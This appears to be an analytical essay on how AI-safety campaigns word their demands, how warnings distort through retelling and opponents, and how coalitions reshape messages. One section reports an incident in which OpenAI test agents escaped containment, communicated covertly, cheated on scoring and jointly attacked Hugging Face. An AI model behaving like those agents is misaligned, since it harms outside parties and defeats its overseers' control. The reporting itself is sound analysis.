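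Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, narrow tools could continue, but developers could build more capable general systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had those systems under control. This may stop as much as a ban does until someone can meet the condition. It sounds more reasonable than a ban because a company could in principle earn permission, but it is much longer, and its force depends on how strict the authority is.

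Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar said that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced it, two other representatives introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents, Common Dreams reported, and a legislator who wants to seem concerned about AI will usually have a milder bill like this to support.

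But a bill can be useful even if it is too blunt to pass. Forsberg's freeze never became law either, but it still built a base of support for arms control. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which gave alarmed insiders a specific proposal to support in public. The bill also changed how other proposals look. Compared with its prison sentences, voluntary guidelines look timid and a pause with conditions now looks like a compromise.

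The bill's precise text also makes distortions easier to refute, at least for people who read it. One widely read post on the day of the announcement stated that the bill would pause all AI development in the United States. Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems, and anyone can check the post's claim against the bill. A similar claim about "Freeze AI Now" would be harder to refute from those three words alone.

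### Meeting a demand in name only

The pause letter of March 2023 shows how little a company might have to do to comply with a demand. The letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which had come out days earlier. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-4's successor and would not be for some time. OpenAI could therefore have met much of the demand without changing its plans. But Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company of his own that July.

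Six months was short but definite, whereas a condition is easier to satisfy on paper. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules, which need not be strict. A president who wanted to end the pause could hire quickly and issue lenient rules. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong it, perhaps for years, by refusing to fund the department.

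The condition in the superintelligence statement is vague in another way. "Broad scientific consensus" might mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%, and the signatories don't say who would survey the researchers. The accompanying context, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools could bring. That makes it easier for people who like AI to sign, but a company could use the same distinction between tools and superintelligence to describe its next model as a tool.

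Campaigners can reduce this risk by specifying in the demand who checks compliance and what counts as failure. Kaplan's proposals include independent evaluators inside the companies. A demand such as "no larger training runs until inspectors can verify the limit" is still short, and a company could not easily claim to have met it without the inspectors.

### Half a victory, or a six-week delay

Companies began to use the campaigners' language in 2026. In January, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. In February, Anthropic head Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on a similar condition. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. By late July, more than 1,200 workers at four leading companies had asked the US government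 to help build a plan for a slowdown, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei dropped the condition and wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models.

It is reasonable for a company that fears losing to a rival to slow down only if others do, but this condition lets each company support a slowdown indefinitely while it waits for the rest. OpenAI went further in September, when it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", but their essay names no outside body to verify such pauses, according to The Rupture Brief.

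On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the next model's main training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A concession like this might weaken a movement, as Meyer argues Reagan's return to negotiation did in the 1980s. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

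Part of the reason is that Anthropic has rivals. Suppose three companies are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system, and one of them starts 42 days late. In two cases out of three, another company would have been first anyway, so the date of the first dangerous system doesn't change. In the remaining case it moves by at most 42 days, and by less if a rival is close behind, so the average postponement can't exceed 14 days. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, and whatever it learns could make the delayed run more productive.

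Whether the delay counts as a victory depends on the wording of the demand. Someone who marched behind "Slow down AI" could fairly say that a leading company had slowed down. The pledge that Team Human's supporters signed calls for a global slowdown by international agreement, and one company's decision does not meet it. The six-week delay is about a quarter of what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted from every lab. It does nothing to satisfy people who want a freeze or a prohibition.

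It is too soon to tell whether Amodei's announcement has lost any campaign its supporters. Hundreds of people still marched in London five days later, though they had presumably planned to before it. The delay could even help recruitment, since it is hard to dismiss a danger as science fiction when a company postpones its own product because of it. The greater risk is that politicians who were under pressure to act will decide that the companies are handling the problem. A campaign whose demand specifies a length of time, a list of companies and an inspector can show those politicians which of these terms the delay fails to meet, while one that asked only for a slowdown will first have to explain why this one doesn't count.

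## How warnings are altered in retelling and by opponents

A demand that names a length of time, a list of companies and an inspector helps a campaign only if people hear all of those terms. Most people will hear about the demand from a friend, a video or a news report, and each retelling may leave something out. Opponents may also change it deliberately. Psychologists have measured how ordinary retelling changes a warning, and in some political disputes anyone can compare opponents' versions with the original text.

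### Passing a warning down a line

Researchers usually study retelling with a diffusion chain, in which each person passes a message to the next. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes 15 chains of up to ten people who talked about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six press articles, then discussed them with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

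Facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain of conversations, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all three distorted. People later in the chain added seven of their own, two of which survived. Across all the chains, each piece of information had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step, and a higher chance in the first two. Although everyone who started a chain had read the same articles, one chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

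Negative statements survived retelling better than positive ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. People also tended to drop the parts of the message that conflicted with their own view of how dangerous the chemical was. The link between people's views and what they passed on was weak (a correlation of 0.25), but when the researchers simulated longer chains, biases like these could turn even a balanced message into a one-sided one. A warning about AI might therefore grow more frightening among worried people and milder among everyone else, without anyone intending to mislead.

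Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared how people pass on information about nuclear power, which they dread, and food additives, which they mostly don't. They ran 14 chains of eight people, in which each person wrote a message for the next. Each chain began with documents containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Messages about nuclear power became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no clear trend. Extinction is at least as dreadful as a nuclear accident, so warnings about it may also become more negative as people retell them.

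Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy by splitting each chain after the fifth person and showing the original documents to the sixth person on one branch. That person distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% on the other branch. The messages stayed about as negative, but with only seven chains per subject, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

In the University of Warwick's press release, Hills said that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction". The tone of the messages fits that claim, but their content became much more accurate when people saw the source again.

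People who already knew more about the subject passed on less negative messages, which somewhat supports the idea that public understanding protects a warning from distortion. But the effect was clear only for food additives, and for nuclear power it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

False reassurances can spread faster than true warnings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* found this in a game where players in a network could signal danger or safety to their neighbours. In a similar game, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false all-clears spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further after that. Players may have needed to see a disaster before they took warnings seriously. The public has not seen an AI catastrophe,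 so reassurance may still spread more easily than warnings.

### How many claims survive

A toy model shows why campaigners like short messages. Suppose a message contains *k* essential claims, and each claim survives one retelling with probability *r*. The chance that the whole message survives *n* retellings is

P(intact) = *r*^(*kn*)

If *r*, the chance that a claim survives one retelling, is 0.9, a message with one claim has a 73% chance of surviving three retellings (0.9³ = 0.73). A message with five claims has a 21% chance of surviving intact (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). "Pause AI" contains one claim, while "Pause the largest training runs for two years, exempt medical tools, and let inspectors check that China does the same" contains about five.

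Moussaïd and colleagues' results suggest that 0.9 is optimistic. If a claim has a one in five chance of disappearing at each retelling, *r* is about 0.8, or lower if distorted claims also count as lost. At 0.8, a single claim survives three retellings 51% of the time, and five claims all survive 3.5% of the time.

The model assumes that every claim is equally easy to remember, that people lose each claim independently, and that nobody restores a lost claim or adds a false one. Because it assumes independence, the model underestimates how often long messages survive. Someone who remembers the exemption for medicine probably remembers the two years as well, and if people always kept or lost all five claims together, the long message would survive as often as the short one. People also remember a slogan better than a detail from the fourth of six articles, so *r* is probably higher for a well-made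 demand than for facts about triclosan.

A campaign can also protect its message by reducing the number of retellings or by making its claims more memorable. At an *r* of 0.8, a five-claim message has a 33% chance of surviving one retelling intact, but only about a 3.5% chance of surviving three. A campaign that gets people to read its own page can therefore use a longer demand than one that depends on rumour. If more memorable phrasing raised *r* to 0.95, all five claims would survive three retellings 46% of the time, nearly as often as a single claim at 0.8.

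The model also counts "Freeze AI Now" as intact when everyone repeats the words, even if each person imagines a different freeze.

### The dispute over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Critics repeated several claims about the bill that its text supported only in part or not at all.

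| Claim | What the bill provided | The fair objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Early versions made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which punishes knowingly false statements; the final version dropped this | No one had settled how to test for such dangers, so honest developers couldn't be sure their statements would stand up |
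| It would crush start-ups | It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and modified versions on which someone had spent more than $10 million | Many start-ups build on models that large companies release freely, and would suffer if the companies stopped |
| Its "kill switch" would end open-source AI | In the final version, developers had to be able to shut down models under their own control, not copies other people had downloaded | Developers would still have owed reasonable care over harm that others might cause with those copies |

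The start-up investor Y Combinator made the claim about jail in June 2024, when the bill still mentioned perjury. It was an exaggeration even then, and anyone who repeated it in September was describing a clause that no longer existed. A campaign can keep its slogan fixed, but legislators amend the bill it supports for months, and critics can go on attacking an old version.

OpenAI also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. His reply addresses companies that think they can escape the bill by moving, but not engineers who would rather start a company somewhere with fewer lawsuits.

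Newsom himself objected to the bill without distorting it. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters often said that the bill only held companies to promises they had already made. The companies had promised to test their models, but nobody can sue over a voluntary promise, whereas the bill would have let California's attorney general take the companies to court.

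SB 1047 would have placed little direct burden on ordinary people. If the cost hypothesis is right, this should have made the bill harder to attack. But its opponents said it would burden people whom voters might sympathise with, such as founders of small companies and programmers who share their work. Less burdensome measures may still be harder to exaggerate, but opponents exaggerated the burdens of this one.

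### Campaign money and the word "hoax"

Opponents of AI regulation have since put far more money into elections. In August 2025 investors and technology executives announced Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta also set up its own committees. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

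Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. An affiliated committee attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use. That attack could turn voters against Bores without mentioning AI. None of the three conditions protects a campaign from an opponent who changes the subject.

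On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He was accusing campaigners of bad faith, not misstating what they claim or want, so this wasn't a distortion. It may do more damage than one, because people who believe the accusation have no reason to listen to the argument. But by early November, according to Reuters, Trump was telling reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

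### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment and searched for the test answers.

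The most independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August and describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring. The investigators also report that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway, partly to help other agents.

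OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. Both accounts describe cheating. It could not raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they had worried about.

People who wanted stricter rules mostly told the story accurately in July. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade rewrote OpenAI's announcement "without cybersecurity jargon", The National (2026) reported. In the same article, Representative Greg Casar called the incident "extremely alarming" and asked for independent safety tests, mandatory reporting of security incidents and international cooperation. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) summarised the incident as one model stealing the answers to a test. This summary closely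 followed OpenAI's first account, but the August reports made it look too simple.

The numbers grew in later versions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described "thousands" of agents collaborating. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, kept the figure of 1,200 but wrote that all of the agents conspired to break out. Gardels also wrote that Amodei had acknowledged that humans "are losing control" of the latest models. But a few lines later, Gardels quotes Amodei as saying that progress "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" if left unchecked. Some people also claimed that OpenAI had hacked four companies. OpenAI had reported that its models used four accounts on four other services, a much smaller intrusion than the one at Hugging Face.

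Other accounts served the companies. Hugging Face had used a freely available Chinese model to analyse the attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, shared posts praising the model's "heroic stand". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected that the model had only looked over the records afterwards. But it also exaggerated, adding that OpenAI's system had got everything it wanted. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity, and the later reports found that the agents had gained nothing that would help them cheat on the test.

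People often played the incident down by saying that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails, a response *Notes from the other existential risk* also mentions. This is partly true, because OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, which the test required. But it had not given them open access to the internet or told them to attack another company. About four in ten Americans believe that AI can only do what humans tell it to, and they may easily take the reduced safeguards as a full explanation. Knowing how developers train AI would help people recognise that this account is misleading.

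Some people who worry about AI also claimed too much, arguing that the incident showed that current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI pursue the intended aims, don't work. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, called this argument invalid, based on a guess that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. He also feared that worried people would "look foolish when more evidence comes out", a sensible fear for any campaign that makes claims within days of an event.

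### The charge that warnings are marketing

Since at least 2023, critics have suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The suspicion returned in July, when a reader quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described reports about OpenAI's models as "basically a marketing pitch". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous.

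The evidence is against the incident having been a stunt. Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026), which sets back a company racing its rivals. Astral Codex Ten made the same point about the pause, but promised to withdraw it if OpenAI turned out to have needed the break for other reasons. Wijk and colleagues took no money from OpenAI and received over a thousand complete transcripts of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

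A milder version of the charge is more persuasive. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, argues in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a story about AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, also saw the announcement as public relations, but thought the more important story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing safeguards and failing to watch the results. OpenAI's August account partly supports this. A team there had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what this meant.

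Hutchins and the campaigners could want much the same rules. A campaign that describes the incident as a company losing control of its product can accept his criticism and still use the story. This description also gives people someone to be angry at, and in Social Change Lab's British trial, anger was associated with willingness to act.

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. A locksmith profits when people fear burglars, but that doesn't show that a street is safe. The sensible response is to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the warning. This is harder with AI, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

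### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows how much fear can shift public opinion even when very few people are harmed. A reactor at the Pennsylvania power station partly melted down, but most estimates put the damage to public health near zero. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Afterwards, about 45% held each view.

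When the Three Mile Island accident happened, people already had a picture of the danger. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and magazines compared the accident to it. The plant's owners strengthened the comparison by giving reassurances that they had to withdraw. One spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown, but federal regulators soon said there was.

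Poor understanding made people more afraid. In a *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents thought the accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is impossible with a power reactor's fuel. Once people have started to worry, ignorance of a technology can lead them to exaggerate its danger. Ignorance therefore doesn't always favour the technology's makers, although campaigners who want to teach the public about AI sometimes assume it does.

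Before Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry had accidents that drew much less attention, including some that killed workers. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why the Hugging Face incident drew attention when little about it was new. The reasons may be similar. By July 2026 people had films and years of warnings to compare it with. OpenAI's story also got worse over the summer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company initially treated the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to strategies nobody intended. OpenAI published these revisions itself, unlike the owners of Three Mile Island.

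One investigator wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The Three Mile Island accident suggests that even a strong public reaction may not produce good rules. President Carter appointed a commission and reorganised the nuclear regulator, but the regulator's own reviews later found that it often failed to inspect plants properly. Construction slowed in the 1980s, partly because nuclear power had already become more expensive. People who lived near the plant had a reason to stay involved, whereas hardly anyone outside two companies felt any effect from the Hugging Face break-in.

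### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument, and explaining what is wrong with it, before they encounter it. The name comes from vaccination, because people first see a weakened form of the argument. In 2017 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested it on about 2,000 Americans. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet raised their estimates of that figure by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a misleading petition that denied the agreement, the gain vanished. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved 6.5 points of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved almost 13.

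These results are fairly typical. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined about 50 earlier tests in 2010 and found that inoculated people resisted an attack better than people who had received no message, by 0.43 standard deviations on average. That means about two-thirds of inoculated people would resist better than the average person without a message. Effects outside the laboratory are smaller. When Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short inoculation videos as YouTube adverts, viewers questioned within a day were about 5 percentage points better at spotting a manipulative technique.

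The protection also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of online games wore off within about two weeks unless people got a reminder. A fight over a bill can last a year, so a campaign would have to repeat its warnings. Some researchers have found that inoculation games make people more suspicious of true news as well as false, which would be bad for a campaign that needs people to believe something alarming.

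Opponents can also inoculate people against warnings. Someone who has heard that AI companies exaggerate dangers to sell products will have a reason ready to dismiss the next warning, whether or not it is true. The best reply is probably evidence from outside the companies, and campaigners will have to keep supplying it.

### Costs, quotations and fixed wording

A campaign can raise the objections to its own demand before its opponents do. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research found that messages which mention an objection and answer it are slightly more persuasive than messages which ignore it, while those which mention it without answering it are slightly less persuasive. So a campaign that admits a pause could delay new medicines should also say how it would protect medical research. This defence suits attacks that exaggerate the demand's downsides, because listeners will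 already have heard a figure or an exemption that they can compare with the attack.

Campaigners seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they express it in numbers. In experiments led by Anne Marthe van der Bles in 2020, giving a range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while describing the uncertainty vaguely in words reduced it more. A campaigner could safely quote the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% from 2023 and add that a minority were far more worried.

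Quoting developers makes it harder to accuse campaigners of inventing the danger. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted by Platformer, commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. After July, a campaign could ask OpenAI whether its models had reached that level, and the campaign would not have to propose a rule of its own. Exact quotations also let readers catch mistakes, as they can by comparing Amodei's "could outrun" with Gardels's summary. But opponents can dismiss quotations from executives as marketing, and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups found them less convincing than a plain account of the incident. Campaigners may do better to quote what a company has promised or reported than what its head fears.

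Fixed wording has the most direct experimental support, since Jagiello and Hills's participants distorted the message far less when they could see the original again. However, it works only if people look at the original. PauseAI used a different kind of written record after someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026 and online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and replied that the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Readers can use those details to judge the label for themselves, although many people who saw it will never have seen the reply.

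Campaigners also damage their own message. Miller's account of why people joined PauseAI in September 2026 turned the reported 10 percent chance of extinction into a statement that AI researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This kept the date but dropped the probability, and it left unclear whether "AI researchers" meant all of them or a few. Russell's remark in PauseAI's press release that most experts put the risk between 10 and 50 percent is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' median of 5 percent, though his figure assumed that companies build superintelligence and the survey's did not. An opponent can use one such exaggeration to discredit the accurate claims beside it without distorting anything.

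## How allies and coalitions change the message

A campaign can check its own figures and wording, but it can't control what its allies say. To draw much bigger crowds, groups such as PauseAI would probably need the support of trade unions, environmentalists, parents or churches, which have their own demands. Anton Leicht expects the allies' demands to take priority over the campaign's.

### Leicht's case against a movement

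Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that most people who want AI regulated did not reach that view by reading about loss of control, and that years of magazine covers about the danger have not made it a political platform. He concludes that organisers who want a crowd must appeal to what people already feel about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies. The message tests in Britain and the United States, in which extinction came last, support this conclusion.

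Leicht also argues that movements struggle to change their demands. People who join a movement commit themselves to a vague idea and a specific request, and they judge the movement by its progress on the request, so changing it feels like betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing because the technology does. His examples of requests that were already outdated were a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a training threshold of 10^25 operations. A year later, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar put the same threshold in their bill.

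Some movements can change their demands because they have a clear measure of progress. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits while everyone kept counting road deaths. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, so Leicht concludes that the movement will become an "everything bagel of populist commitments" as members drift towards neighbouring causes with more visible victories.

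A movement that drifted would be useless, and Leicht thinks it would also do harm. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If donors had visibly paid to create that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturf (a fake grassroots campaign). Experts would suffer too, because few people can tell one AI safety organisation from another. Opponents could blame a careful research group for the worst thing a protester says, especially if the same donors fund both.

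Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

### The replies

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wrote an angry reply under the essay. He argued that no small group in San Francisco has the right to decide who discusses a threat to everyone's children, and that people believe their neighbours far more than experts. Leicht answered that he welcomes public engagement and objects only to "building and incubating" it. He added that nobody needs to build a movement if the concern is genuine.

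The nuclear freeze movement is evidence against Leicht's last point. Randall Forsberg and Randy Kehler built it deliberately, with a written proposal and ballots in chosen districts, and being asked for their votes did not make its supporters any less sincere. Leicht's objection does hold for funding, because a campaign that depends on a few large donations is easier to call astroturf than one funded by its members' subscriptions.

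Another reader questioned whether changing demands weakens a movement. Leicht had cited the Brexit coalition, which he said was held together by one policy and could not have moved on to another issue. The reader replied that much the same coalition has since regrouped around migration under the same leader, who says that elites thwarted Brexit. A movement for a pause could likewise keep expanding its goals and blame AI executives for each failure. The reader conceded that this rarely makes for good policy, but it would solve Leicht's problem of how the movement survives.

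Advocates of a movement also point out that policy without public backing is easily reversed. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. The American example is limited evidence, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order, popular or not. Leicht himself provides better evidence with the vote of the 99 senators, who protected state AI laws when they thought voters cared.

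In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will eventually legislate on AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. If people worried about extinction stay away, the law will reflect everyone else's worries. McCoy blames job losses, surveillance and data centres on the same few unaccountable investors and executives, who operate without guardrails.

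Union leaders who appeared with Sanders in April 2026 attacked "AI oligarchs", but Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that they called for an equitable rollout with workers in charge, under which companies would go on building AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that such alliances would also bring in inaccurate claims. He told Transformer that the two sides already disagree about how much water data centres use.

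A coalition can survive mixed motives when its members want the same outcome. The nuclear freeze campaign held pacifists and retired admirals together because both wanted to halt the arms race. Unions that want a fair AI rollout and campaigners who want no rollout have a harder problem because their goals conflict. Researchers can check whether this conflict has damaged the message so far.

### Who signed and who marched

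*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the widest range of supporters of any recent statement on AI. The Future of Life Institute convened its authors, who ratified the text in New Orleans. Its endorsers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, along with PauseAI and ControlAI. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, both signed it.

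The declaration contains 33 principles. One, worded almost exactly like the October 2025 statement, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Two others would also restrict what companies may build, banning systems that improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown and requiring review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones. Most of the rest concern children, privacy, monopolies, labelling and legal liability.

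The ban on superintelligence came through the negotiation intact, but the press release never mentions superintelligence. In that release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute and highlighted three principles: no legal personhood for AI, labels on bots, and criminal liability for executives. A journalist's summary, which the Institute for Family Studies reposted as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, likewise stresses concentrated power, children and families, and human agency.

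The institute that did this had itself organised the superintelligence statement only five months earlier, so hostility doesn't explain it. Its own polling suggests a motive. The ban had 69% support, the lowest of the individual principles for which the institute published a figure, while protecting children from exploitation had 77%. A press officer with room for three examples would sensibly choose popular ones. Many of the same people, including Bannon and Rice, had endorsed the October statement. It made only one demand, so reporters had no other to pick, and Futurism's *Brother, Spare Some Tokens* summed it up as a call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence.

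Irreplaceable has a narrower coalition and a blunter demand. Of the 22 partners it listed for its October walkout, only three (Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race) seem to work mainly on AI. Four are environmental groups, most of the others organise young people, women, immigrants or workers on the American left, and none is recognisably conservative.

Extinction was nonetheless prominent in the group's appeal. The walkout page opened with warnings from people at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Below them, Irreplaceable promised not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". Extinction was less prominent on the day of the walkout. KQED reported signs in San Francisco that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's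 *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that students at a college north of New York City talked about entry-level jobs and classmates who can no longer write an essay. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) reported that organisers in Boston expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

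The word "freeze" reached nearly everyone, though. KQED described a demand for a pause in development, and News 12 put "AI freeze" in its headline, although its last line changed this to "stronger regulations". The demand spread further than the reason for it. This matters if a politician later offers protection for entry-level jobs instead of a freeze, because a student who came out of concern about jobs may think that is a good offer.

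Climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions started Irreplaceable, then adopted the warnings about extinction. This differs from the capture Leicht imagined, in which AI safety groups start a movement and lose it to their allies. Irreplaceable's stated strategy is to begin with existing anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children, and end with "a legal wall" against AI that puts humans at risk. Its recruitment page lists preventing dangerous superintelligence as one of three aims.

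The London march of 5 December 2026 was never mainly about limiting frontier AI. Pull the Plug organised it, with Extinction Rebellion as co-organiser according to Mills. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complained of misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, asked for "greater democratic oversight and regulation", and invited people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It did not mention superintelligence. In its *About Us*, the group describes itself as neither against technology nor "anti-AI", and it wants citizens' assemblies with binding powers.

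Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where a company plans to build a large data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and councillor, told Camilla Royle of *Socialist Worker* that the data centre would need billions of litres of water in a very dry year, a claim the company disputes. Another speaker opposed a data centre at an old brewery site in east London, and a student spoke about unemployment. Royle may have chosen speakers to suit a socialist newspaper's readers. But Mills saw placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us", so fear of losing control was still part of the protest.

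PauseAI's protest outside Downing Street on 15 September is a useful comparison because one group organised it around one demand. Foot reported both the extinction warning and the demand that the government stop companies developing the next generation of AI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) kept the warning in its headline but described the demand as "stronger safeguards", which was the reverse of what happened in October.

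| Campaign | Limit on frontier AI in the organisers' text | On signs and in speeches | In press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Yes, among 33 principles | No rally; missing from the launch announcement | Power, children and human agency stood out |
| PauseAI at Downing Street, September 2026 | Yes, the only demand | Central to the director's remarks | Extinction kept; demand sometimes softened |
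| Irreplaceable's walkout, October 2026 | Yes, "Freeze AI Now" | Mostly jobs, water, learning and corporate power | Freeze kept; extinction mostly absent |
| March Against the Machines, December 2026 | No | Mostly data centres, housing and jobs | Data centres and control of technology companies |

In these cases, the organisers' choice of demand explains the coverage better than the number of allies does. Reporters usually repeated some version of the limit when it was the headline demand, and wrote about something else when it was one item among many or absent. Four events and a handful of reports are too few to establish a rule, though, and the coverage of PauseAI's protest may also reflect the news about extinction that had filled the papers the week before.

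### How an issue becomes partisan

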